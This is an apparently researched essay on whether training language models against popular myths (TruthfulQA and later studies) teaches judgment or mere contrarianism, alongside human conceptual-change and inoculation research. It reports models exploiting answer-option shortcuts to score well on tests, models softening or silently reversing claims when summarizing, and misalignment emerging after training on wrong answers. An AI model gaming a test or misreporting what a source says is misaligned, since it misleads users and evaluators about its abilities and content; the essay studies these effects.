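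Before October 2026, an accurate answer to whether ETH was true would have been that most complexity theorists thought so but nobody had proved it. A language model that stated ETH as a fact would have been overconfident. A model that denied it because experts believed it would have been right by luck, and the same habit would have led it to deny the Unique Games Conjecture. The theorems that begin "if ETH is true" are still correct because their proofs establish the whole conditional. They no longer give any reason to think that their problems are hard, but as Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity, those problems may be hard anyway.

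## What do models learn from training against common misconceptions?

To stop a model from repeating popular falsehoods, a developer needs a collection of them. The best-known is TruthfulQA, which Lin and colleagues released in 2021. It contains 817 short questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, each of which invites a false answer that some people believe. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

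TruthfulQA is good at detecting models that repeat myths. But if a model avoids the myths, the test can't show whether it has learned to judge claims or only to avoid popular answers.

### How TruthfulQA works

Lin and colleagues wrote the questions in two rounds. They first wrote questions they thought some people would get wrong, tried each one several times on the largest GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they kept without trying them on the model.

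An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, was truthful on 58% of the questions. The human baseline comes from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, and was truthful on 94% of them. The table splits the true answers into informative and uninformative ones.

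| | True | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-3, default prompt | 37% | 14% | 23% |
| Largest GPT-3, default prompt | 20% | 18% | 2% |
| Largest GPT-3, prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58% | 21% | 37% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 7% |

The prompt nearly tripled the largest model's truthfulness, but almost all of the gain came from answers like "I have no comment". True and informative answers rose by only three percentage points, and 42% of the model's answers were still false. The prompt had mainly made GPT-3 more likely to avoid the question rather than better at rejecting myths, which a developer could not have seen from the truthfulness scores alone.

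With the default prompt, the largest GPT-3 was less truthful than the smallest. Lin and colleagues attribute this to bigger models being better at predicting what people write, including their myths, and call the resulting errors *imitative falsehoods*. The table suggests that this is only part of the explanation, since the smallest model also owed much of its truthfulness score to uninformative answers. The largest model gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative, but also repeated many more myths.

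Lin and colleagues had selected many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 model answered them incorrectly, which might have biased the test against it. But they found the same pattern in GPT-Neo/J, a model family they had not used to select questions, where the largest model was 17 points less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When they changed one to three words in questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones, so the trouble came from the myths rather than the questions' phrasing.

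### What has happened since 2021

The trend with size soon reversed. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human preferences, improved with size among its largest versions, though slowly. Lin and colleagues extended a straight line through its multiple-choice scores and estimated that a model with $10^{20}$ parameters, hundreds of millions of times as many as GPT-3, would still get only 48%. They expected progress to be faster than that, and it was. By January 2025, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the highest scorers were often the most capable models overall, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that current models come close to the human score on the latest version of the test.

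That latest version exists because the right answer in the original multiple-choice form could often be guessed from the options alone. Researchers like multiple choice because it is easy to grade, whereas written answers need a human or another model to judge them. Lin and colleagues had trained a version of GPT-3 to do this, but *HalluLens* (2025) notes that this judge has since been deprecated. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice form without seeing the questions. Among other patterns, it uses the fact that if only one option can be right and two mean the same thing, both must be wrong. An option that looks unlike all the others is also likely to be right.

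In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, released a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer, which removes both tricks. Other papers, including *Truth Neurons* (2025), have used this version. Nearly all models scored higher with two options than with several, and Evans and colleagues inferred from this that the extra options had not helped models much. This is weak evidence, because random guessing scores 50% with two options and less with more options.

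The new version has its own flaw. Namjoo and colleagues built a classifier that uses only six superficial features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations. Without the question, it correctly labels 68.9% of the answers as true or false. The number of negations is the most useful feature, and accuracy falls to 62.5% without it. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a small language model that reached 83% after training on the answers alone. That figure is harder to interpret, because a model can recognize "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" as a myth without the question.

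None of this proves that models get their scores by such tricks, but *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* suggests that they can. It compared 27 models on 15 question sets, some general and some built for other purposes, with and without the answer options in view. Models trained to reason at length were especially good at exploiting the options, though this result is not specific to TruthfulQA.

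### The selection problem

Negation gives the answers away because the correct response to many myths is some kind of "no". If someone asks what happens when you crack your knuckles a lot, for example, the true answer is that nothing in particular happens. Namjoo and colleagues removed the most revealing pairs until their classifier did hardly better than chance on the remaining 476. This dealt with the wording, but the popular answers in those pairs are still false, because Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to test for popular falsehoods.

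Suppose a developer trains a model on all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which Lin and colleagues meant only as a test, and rewards it for correct answers. The model could earn the reward without weighing any evidence. If each question has two options, it could work out which answer most people would give and pick the other. The same would apply to any training set made up only of popular falsehoods.

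A language model could easily use the shortcut, because it can predict fairly well what people tend to say. Most of the models from 2021 scored below chance on the original multiple-choice form, so someone who knew only which answers those models chose could have beaten random guessing by avoiding them.

However, a model might not learn the shortcut. Human writing contains many debunkings as well as myths, so a capable model may already know that knuckle-cracking is harmless and need only learn to say so. Post-training normally also includes many questions whose popular answer is right, and a model that avoided popular answers would lose reward on those. If the developer added 817 popular truths to the 817 myths, the popular answer would be right half the time, so popularity alone would no longer help the model tell whether an answer was right.

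An experiment could show whether this training teaches a model to reject claims because they are popular. A researcher would train one copy of a model only to reject popular falsehoods, and another to reject the same falsehoods and accept an equal number of popular truths. Both copies would then judge new claims, some popular and some not. If the first copy had learned to reject popular claims, it would reject more popular truths than the second copy or the original model, without becoming equally suspicious of unpopular claims. The right answer should be "no" to some questions and "yes" to others, because otherwise a model that had only learned to say "no" would look contrarian.

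Researchers could also test a model by varying how popular the same claim seems. For example, they could ask it whether exercise lowers blood pressure, then ask again after mentioning that most people think so. A contrarian model would be less likely to say yes the second time.

A direct test of this kind is hard to find, although one may exist. Namjoo and colleagues studied how answers are worded rather than the effects of training. Lin and colleagues came closer with trivia questions that keep the form of TruthfulQA questions without the myth, but they tested them on models that had not been trained on TruthfulQA. The closest training experiments each address only part of the problem.

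### When a narrow lesson spreads

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught models to make algebra mistakes so that the models could imitate students. This is the reverse of correcting a misconception, so it is only an analogy for overcorrection, but it shows what can happen when every training example pushes a model in the same direction.

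Researchers first trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters until each could solve at least 90% of linear equations across 16 types. Then they taught each model a single misconception, such as expanding $3(x+2)$ to $3x+2$, using 100 to 3,200 worked examples. The models learned the mistake, but they also got worse at types of equation where it could not arise. In effect, they had learned that they should get the working wrong, but not when to make this particular mistake.

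When Liu and colleagues mixed correct solutions in with the wrong ones, the models recovered much of their accuracy on the unaffected equations for most misconceptions. They tested a quarter as many correct examples as wrong ones, half as many, and equal numbers. For one model, 200 to 400 correct examples were enough, and it still reproduced the intended mistake 90% to 95% of the time. By analogy, adding a fairly small number of popular truths might stop a model from rejecting popular claims in general.

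When Liu and colleagues taught models ten misconceptions at once, they didn't need to add correct examples. The models could reproduce the errors, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing many kinds of error helped the models tell wrong reasoning from right. This doesn't show that training on a varied collection of myths would be safe, because the ten algebra mistakes have little in common, whereas myths about knuckles, mirrors and vaccines are all widely believed. Adding more myths would strengthen the association between being widely believed and being false.

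To learn the misconceptions, the models also needed examples that showed the working. When Liu and colleagues trained them only on wrong final answers, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even after up to 1,600 examples. If debunking works similarly, just labelling a myth false may teach a model less about what is wrong with it than an explanation would.

### Errors that agree with each other

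Developers would have less to correct if models sorted true claims from false ones during pretraining. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether small models trained from scratch on mathematics do this. In the main training set, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of this set, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

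To see which solution a model preferred, Krestnikov compared the probability it gave to the correct one with the total probability it gave to all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced. If $p$ is the probability of the correct solution and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ are the probabilities of the wrong ones, the correct solution's share is

$$\frac{p}{p + q_1 + \dots + q_k}.$$

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors in that text were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the truth. It scored about 49% when the errors followed a consistent false rule, so it had no preference. The contrast also held in models of up to 3 billion parameters, although with one false rule of a different design, the correct answer was preferred 55.6% of the time.

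The formula's sum over wrong answers matters because one-to-one comparisons can be misleading. Suppose an error can take ten forms and a model merely copies frequencies. It gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one, so the correct answer wins every one-to-one comparison even though the model has no preference for it. In such comparisons, the 86-million-parameter model chose correctly 87% of the time. Krestnikov used them in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew several of its conclusions after correcting for this.

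A popular myth resembles a consistent false rule, because people who believe that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis all give the same wrong answer, whereas people who guess at a half-remembered date give many different ones. In Krestnikov's experiments, the model's preference for the false rule grew as the rule became more common. When it appeared in 60% of the solutions, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons.

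This too is an analogy, and it concerns undercorrection rather than overcorrection. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from text in which people argue about myths. Still, the results give a reason to expect that some popular falsehoods will survive pretraining. Developers who avoid overcorrection by not training against misconceptions may therefore leave those falsehoods in place.

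### What if the answer key is wrong?

Anyone who trains a model to reject myths has to decide which claims are myths. Lin and colleagues showed an outside reader 100 of their questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the reader disagreed with them on 7. They suspect some of these were the reader's mistakes, but if 7% of the answer key were wrong, training on all 817 questions would teach the model about 57 falsehoods.

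Training a model on wrong answers might also harm its behavior on unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For trivia, a mild error might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then asked the model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, roughly those that showed harmful intentions or behavior. When the training answers were about mathematics, the mildest errors led to 4% misaligned answers and the most extreme to over 60%.

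The less the model had believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became. Training did not fully change the model's beliefs. The model gave wrong answers when answering freely, but it still assigned more probability to the true answer when offered a list of options. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this conflict between the model's answers and its beliefs may cause the misalignment.

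These studies did not examine answer keys, so applying their results to one is an inference. A key with a few subtle mistakes would probably do much less harm than their training sets, in which every answer was wrong. The most harmful entries would be those that the model has strong reason to reject.

A correct answer key could cause a similar conflict. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that an update that contradicts a model's beliefs looks false to the model, even if it is true. If a model firmly believes a myth, training it to state the truth may teach it to say something it does not believe. They did not test this, because they used only facts that the model already had right.

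They did find that the way a falsehood is presented affects how much misalignment it causes. For 12 real events, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union, they trained the model on a false outcome in two ways. One set of training answers came from a model told to answer incorrectly, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the false outcome was true. The story-based answers caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, apparently because the model came to believe them more. Explaining why a myth is wrong might have the same advantage over just calling it false. Developers could check whether the model believes the correction as well as whether it repeats it.

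### Do models soften true claims?

The closest evidence on overcorrection comes from *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models summarize documents. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair were identical except for a claim presented as the conclusion of a large study. One document contained a claim that models tend to agree with, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other contained one they tend to reject, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. The researchers asked 22 versions of various models to summarize each document in one sentence.

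Zahraei and colleagues considered a summary faithful only if it reported the claim as strongly as the document did. They counted it as hedging if a summary changed what a study had "confirmed" to what it "claims". They also looked for worse changes, such as reversing the claim without telling the reader.

Models softened some claims that a source stated as confirmed, mostly claims they disbelieved. When asked simply for a summary, they faithfully summarized between 94% and 99% of the documents they agreed with, and between 65% and 94% of those they did not. Changing what a source says is a fault even when the source is wrong, but it differs from doubting everything because it depends on the model distinguishing claims it believes from claims it disbelieves.

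Zahraei and colleagues also tested some models at several stages of post-training. Tulu-3 70B was trained first on example dialogues, then on pairs of better and worse answers. The second stage lowered its faithfulness to claims it disbelieved from 92.9% to 65.5%, but lowered its faithfulness to claims it agreed with only from 97.1% to 96.7%. If this training had made the model doubt claims in general, its faithfulness to claims it agreed with should have fallen much further. The training covered far more than popular falsehoods, so these results are evidence about post-training as a whole.

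The results are less reassuring when models reason before they summarize. In that setting, Tulu-3 70B hedged on 12.5% of the true factual and mathematical claims after the first stage of training, and on 10.5% after the second, in which it learned from preferences. Preference learning therefore did not increase this hedging.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed far more, with its faithfulness to claims it agreed with falling from 99.0% when it summarized directly to 42.4% when it reasoned first. It described many of the documents as satire, fiction or thought experiments, and Zahraei and colleagues say that it also doubted correct claims that sounded counterintuitive. This looks like overcorrection, since faithfulness fell for true claims as well as false ones.

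A more innocent explanation for part of this result is that Claude may have doubted the document without doubting the claim. A document announcing that a large team of researchers has confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun is odd, and a careful reader might well wonder whether it was real. Zahraei and colleagues also did not sort the claims by how many people believe them, so the result can't show whether Claude was more suspicious of popular truths than of obscure ones.

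## How do people give up a misconception?

A teacher who only marks an answer wrong doesn't tell the student what to believe instead. For more than forty years, researchers have studied what else it takes for people to give up a misconception, a process they call conceptual change. Their work is about people, but developers face a similar choice when they train a model either to label a myth false or to explain what is wrong with it.

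### Four theories of conceptual change

Four theories have shaped the field. They disagree about what a misconception is, and so about what happens when somebody simply labels it false.

Posner, Strike and colleagues proposed the first in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982). They took their cue from philosophers of science such as Thomas Kuhn, who had argued that scientists rarely drop a central idea until they have a better one. Students, they thought, replace a central idea under much the same four conditions:

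- They are dissatisfied with the old idea because it has left them with problems it can't solve.
- They find the new idea intelligible.
- They find it plausible, meaning that it seems able to solve those problems and fits the other things they know.
- They find it fruitful, because it leads to new insights or questions.

Analogies can help make an idea intelligible. Skopeliti, Kyriakopoulou and Androutsopoulou (2025), in *Changing Pre-Service Teachers' Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning*, describe a text for Greek schoolchildren that compared the Earth to gyros turning on a spit, with only one side facing the fire at a time. Experts, like students, can be slow to accept an idea that seems implausible. Before the twentieth century, physicists were reluctant to accept geologists' estimates of the Earth's age because they knew of no energy source that could have kept the Sun shining for so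 long.

On this theory, a bare label might make a student dissatisfied with an idea, but it doesn't supply a new one. Even dissatisfaction is hard to produce. Posner and colleagues interviewed students and instructors in an introductory physics course about special relativity, which implies that moving clocks run slow and moving rods shrink. One student decided that clock readings were arbitrary, like the zero point of potential energy, and so kept believing in absolute time. A tutor accepted that a moving rod looks shorter but felt it had not really changed.

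Posner and colleagues add that students who lack the standards to judge a theory can accept it only on "nonrational" grounds, such as the teacher's word. That seems too harsh, since deferring to a physicist is often reasonable. But students who only defer learn a claim without the reasons for it, so they will struggle to work out what else follows from it.

The psychologist Michelene Chi explains many stubborn misconceptions as errors of category. Someone who thinks that whales are fish, for example, will also expect them to breathe water. These errors are harder to fix when the right category is a fundamentally different kind of thing. Many students think of heat as a substance that flows between objects, whereas physicists treat it as a transfer of energy. Chi calls moving between such categories an ontological shift. If a teacher says only that heat is not a substance, students who have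 no other category for it will probably keep treating it as one. Telling people that a belief is false should work better when the belief is isolated. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, give the example of the myth that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility, which a reader can drop without changing how they think about viruses.

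Stella Vosniadou argues that children start school with a framework theory, a fairly coherent set of beliefs drawn from everyday experience. *Mental Models of the Day Night Cycle* (1994) calls the deepest of these beliefs presuppositions, and gives the example that unsupported objects fall. If an adult corrects a belief that rests on a presupposition, the child tends to fit the correction around the presupposition, which may create a new misconception.

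Andrea diSessa doubts that most people have a theory to replace. On his "knowledge in pieces" view, intuitive physics consists of many small ideas that people apply when they seem to fit. One is that being closer to a source makes its effect stronger, which is true of campfires and loudspeakers. But it misleads people who say that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun then. Labelling that answer false might correct it but leave the idea to cause a similar mistake elsewhere. Learners shouldn't abandon the idea, though, because it is sometimes right. Yazbec, Borovsky and Kaschak (2019) explain in *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change* that supporters of this view think learners can build such intuitions into a better account instead of rejecting them.

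### Children's ideas of the Earth

The best-known evidence for framework theories comes from Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*. They asked American children in first, third and fifth grade about the shape of the Earth. Many said that it is round, but also that it has an end or edge from which people could fall. Vosniadou and Brewer argued that most of these children were not contradicting themselves, because each was consistently describing an Earth that was not a sphere. They identified five such models:

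- a flat rectangle
- a flat disc
- two Earths, a flat one where people live and a round one up in the sky
- a hollow sphere with people living inside it
- a flattened sphere

Vosniadou and Brewer think that children start with a flat Earth and arrive at models such as the hollow sphere after hearing that the Earth is round. A child who believes that unsupported things fall would expect people on the underside of a ball to drop off. The hollow sphere solves this problem by putting everyone on level ground inside the ball. The child has accepted the lesson but kept the old beliefs about flat ground and falling. If a teacher asks only about the Earth's shape, the child will still answer "round".

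Other researchers think the questions produced many of these models. In *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022) put the same questions to 44 astronomers at the Paris and Toulouse observatories. By the original scoring method, fewer than half had a coherent scientific model of the Earth. The astronomers knew its shape but found many of the questions confusing. Similarly, the anthropologist Tim Ingold thinks that a child called Darcy, who seemed to believe in two Earths, was using "earth" in two senses, for the planet and for the ground.

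Children also do better when the questions are clearer. In an earlier experiment that Nobes and colleagues describe, researchers asked some six- and seven-year-olds to imagine looking at the Earth from a spaceship window before describing its shape. These children gave much more scientific answers than children who were asked the original questions. In *Is the world round or flat*, 59 children aged six to eight chose among answers and physical models, and even the youngest preferred the scientific ones. Choosing a globe is easier than explaining why nobody falls off it, so this method may overestimate what children understand. The spaceship experiment is stronger evidence because the children had to produce their own answers.

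Vosniadou and Brewer therefore probably overestimated how many children had a coherent wrong model. Some of the children may have known a few unconnected facts, which would fit diSessa's view. But people sometimes reinterpret a lesson to fit an old belief, as the physics tutor did with relativity.

### Old beliefs that survive beside new ones

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked what happens to people's original theories when they learn scientific ones. In the full study, published in 2012, adults judged statements as quickly as they could. Some statements were true and intuitive, such as that the Moon orbits the Earth, and others were true but counterintuitive, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun. People were slower and less accurate on the counterintuitive statements. The two statements about orbits have almost the same wording, so reading difficulty is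 unlikely to explain the gap. Researchers have since found the same pattern in subjects including evolution, chemistry and algebra.

Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction* quotes the 2012 paper's conclusion that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" people's first intuitions. Brain imaging gives this some support. According to *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas*, brain areas involved in inhibiting responses are more active when people reason about counterintuitive science, presumably because they have to suppress an intuitive answer.

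A slow answer shows that something interferes with the correct one, but it doesn't show that the person still half believes the old theory. Adults see the Sun move across the sky every day, and that impression might slow them down even if they no longer hold the old theory. In either case, people who have learned the right answer can still give the wrong one under time pressure, so a test without a time limit may overestimate how well a correction has worked.

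### Refutation texts

A refutation text states a misconception, says that it is wrong, and gives the correct explanation. Versteeg, van Loon and colleagues (2020) used one about blood flow in *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*. The text says that many people expect blood to slow down where a vessel narrows, as cars do where a road narrows. It then says this is false, because blood is a liquid and cannot be compressed. Blood speeds up, because the same volume has to pass through a smaller opening in the same time.

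Danielson and colleagues describe one theory, that this format might work because readers have the old and new ideas in mind together and can compare them. The old idea stays in memory, but the new one becomes more likely to come to mind next time. This fits the evidence that old beliefs survive beside new ones.

Danielson and colleagues combined 76 studies, with 10,265 participants, that compared refutation texts with other texts about the same science. Readers of refutation texts scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on accurate beliefs, so the average reader did better than about 64% of the comparison group. They also scored 0.38 standard deviations lower on inaccurate beliefs, though only ten studies measured these. Readers who had only become more sceptical would have scored lower on both, so the results look like better discernment, at least on the subject of each text. The studies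 were not designed to test whether readers also became more doubtful about other subjects.

The benefit of refutation texts varies a good deal. Danielson and colleagues estimate that the effect on accurate beliefs in a new comparison could range from −0.53 to 1.26. If effects follow a bell curve, a refutation text would do no better than ordinary text in about one comparison in five. Danielson's team examined 26 features of the texts, readers and studies, and none explained the variation.

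Two of the individual trials found no overall advantage for refutation texts. Versteeg and colleagues gave 161 medical students either refutation texts or texts with the same explanations but no mention of the misconception. Scores rose by 22.5 percentage points with the refutations and 22.8 without them. Yazbec and colleagues had 157 college students read both kinds of text, and the kind of text had no direct effect on how much they improved. Apparently, a good explanation can produce most of the improvement without mentioning the misconception.

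Versteeg and colleagues also found that confident mistakes were harder to correct. Students who read refutations corrected 36% of the wrong answers they had felt sure of and 61% of those they had doubted.

Adding an analogy to a refutation may help people give up a misconception. Skopeliti and colleagues gave 160 student teachers one of four texts about how pupils learn to manage their own learning. The text with both a refutation and an analogy reduced conflicting beliefs the most, but the students answered questions straight after reading.

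The effect of correcting a misconception can fade quickly. Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo (2020), in *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, gave 64 student teachers refutation texts about misconceptions in education. The students believed the misconceptions less immediately after reading. Thirty days later, their belief had returned almost to its starting level, though it was still slightly weaker than their belief in misconceptions they had read nothing about. In an earlier trial with working teachers, the effect disappeared completely within a month. Neither group changed its plans to use teaching methods based on the misconceptions.

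Corrections do not always fade this fast. Ferrero and colleagues cite a study in which student teachers still benefited two months after a lesson on projectile motion that used demonstrations as well as a text, and Danielson and colleagues mention one in which an advantage lasted six months. The demonstrations may have helped the first correction last. Teachers may also keep hearing educational myths from colleagues and on training courses, which would revive the old belief.

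### Do corrections backfire?

Some researchers have worried that corrections strengthen the beliefs they target. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported the best-known example of this backfire effect in 2010. Participants read a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and some also read a correction. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who didn't read it.

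Danielson and colleagues list three proposed explanations for why corrections might backfire. A correction might overwhelm readers with too many arguments, make the myth more familiar by repeating it, or provoke people whose identity depends on the belief. But later attempts mostly failed to reproduce the effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues, many of them politically divisive, with more than 10,000 people and found no reliable backfire on any issue. Danielson and colleagues also found no sign of widespread backfire, though their evidence is less direct because they compared refutations with other texts instead of with no text. A few people could also react badly without it showing in an average.

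More often, a correction works but leaves some of the false belief behind. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of experiments with 6,878 people, found that corrections had large effects but that misinformation continued to influence people afterwards. This influence persisted more when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the misinformation.

The failure to reproduce the backfire effect is a good reason to keep correcting myths, but it doesn't rule out that people who give up a myth also come to doubt true claims. Researchers who study media-literacy lessons have looked at that risk more directly.

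### From students to models

A language model learns differently from a student. It has never watched the Sun cross the sky, so if it tends to say that the Sun moves around the Earth, it learned this from its training data. Posner's conditions assume a learner who compares ideas and finds one inadequate. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the desired answers more likely, which may happen without any such comparison. The fading of gains within a month also has no close equivalent in models, because a model's parameters stay the same until someone trains it again.

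Some of the findings about people still suggest what to look for in language models. A model may learn to state a correction without changing its related answers, like a child who says that the Earth is round but has an edge. A developer could check for this by also asking about the correction's consequences. Old and new answers may also coexist in a model, as they seemed to in the one that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on wrong answers.

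The most useful hypothesis from this research is that people generalize better when a correct explanation replaces their wrong one than when they are only told that a claim is false. For example, a student can work out that blood slows down in a wide vessel if they know why it speeds up in a narrow one, but not if they have learned only that it doesn't slow down in a narrow one. If the same is true of models, explanations would also give them more to learn from a set of myths than that popular answers are wrong.

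The trials of refutation texts don't test this hypothesis. Both groups usually read an explanation, so the trials measure what a denial adds to an explanation, rather than the reverse. Yazbec and colleagues describe experiments that come closer, in which people read about Mary, a strict vegetarian who later orders a cheeseburger. The order surprised readers less if the story gave a reason (a doctor had told Mary to eat meat) than if it said only that her habits had changed. But these experiments measured how smoothly people read a story, not whether they gave up a misconception.

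Researchers could test the hypothesis on language models by training two copies of one model, one on denials of a set of myths and the other on explanations of why the same myths are wrong, with equal amounts of text. They would then ask both copies about the consequences of each explanation and about unrelated popular truths. The questions about popular truths matter because a model that has practiced explaining why popular beliefs are wrong might become good at inventing reasons to reject true ones, unless it has also practiced explaining why many popular beliefs are right.

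## Does teaching people to spot falsehoods make them doubt what is true?

Correcting a single myth rarely backfires, but many efforts against misinformation are more general. They teach people the signs of a false story so that they can recognize false stories nobody has corrected yet. These lessons might help people tell true stories from false ones, or they might only make people more skeptical of everything. Psychologists disagree about which happens, and most of the dispute is about a kind of lesson called inoculation.

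### How people judge news without a lesson

The harm extra doubt would do depends partly on how much people already doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. People told the two apart well, rating true news as more accurate in 298 of 303 comparisons, and by 1.12 standard deviations on average.

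Participants also made slightly bigger errors about true news than about false news, by 0.32 standard deviations across all the studies. For example, if people rated true news 0.60 and false news 0.36 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings would be 0.40 too low for true news and 0.36 too high for false news. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to increase belief in true news than to reduce belief in false news.

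Pfänder and Altay suggest that many people distrust the news, even though they readily accept most of what others tell them in conversation, where it is usually true. The excess doubt about news came mainly from stories that didn't suit a reader's politics.

The size of this bias depends on the response scale. It was 0.51 standard deviations in studies with a four-point scale but close to zero in studies with a seven-point scale. The evidence that people can tell true news from false is therefore stronger than the evidence that they tend to doubt true news.

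### Games that teach the tricks of fake news

Inoculation, named after vaccination, means showing people a weakened form of a misleading argument and explaining what is wrong with it, in the hope that they will resist stronger versions later. The best-known example is *Bad News*, a 15-minute browser game in which the player produces fake news. The player attracts followers with six techniques, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories, and loses if their credibility falls to zero. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game of the same kind about COVID-19.

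Early trials found that players believed fake news less after the game, but one team left ratings of true news out of its main analysis and another did not report them. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed the raw data from five papers. It measured discernment by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. Its measure of the threshold runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when people lean toward rejecting news. The table shows five of the eight groups of players it analyzed.

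| Game and year of the original paper | Players | Discernment before | Discernment after | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 2021 | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021, first study | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021, second study | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

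Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games did not improve discernment and mostly made people answer "false" more often. The threshold rose in all eight groups, usually by far more than chance would explain. The changes in discernment were tiny, and in the second *Go Viral!* study a control group improved almost as much, from 0.84 to 0.86.

Given these figures, a small benefit is more plausible than the paper's title suggests. Discernment rose in seven of the eight groups and fell in none, and a trial with 96 players is too small to detect a gain of 0.02.

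A higher threshold score also doesn't prove that people lost belief in true news, because the score rises even if they only reject more falsehoods. In the largest study, ratings of the false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the true items changed by at most 0.04. But the study used only two true items, so this is weak evidence about true news in general.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) was a better test of what happens to true claims. Four teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated an earlier experiment, using 8 true tweets instead of 3, along with 24 false ones. About half of the 353 participants played *Bad News* and the rest played Tetris. Among the *Bad News* players, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true tweets by 0.51. Graham and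 colleagues found no improvement in how well players told true tweets from false ones, and calculated that their data were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on this ability as if it had some effect.

This is clear evidence of overcorrection, at least among psychology students in their late teens and early twenties. The four teams' results differed, though. One team found that belief fell by 0.64 for false tweets but only 0.36 for true ones.

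### Fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage

Most people are more likely to see a fact-check than play an inoculation game. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They also tested a redesigned version of each that they hoped would cause less doubt. Participants read two posts on an imitation of Facebook and then rated three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

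The table shows how many points belief changed compared with a control group. A dash means the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

| Intervention | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check that stresses the claim itself (redesigned) | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
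| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting biased news (redesigned) | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
| News coverage that adds how rare misinformation is (redesigned) | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

Hoes and colleagues overgeneralize when they say that all the interventions made factual information less credible. The ordinary tips for spotting fake news had no clear effect on belief in true claims in either country, although the redesigned tips about bias reduced that belief. None of the interventions had a clear effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger. The redesigned versions were generally no better than the ordinary ones, but more than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed what the posts emphasized.

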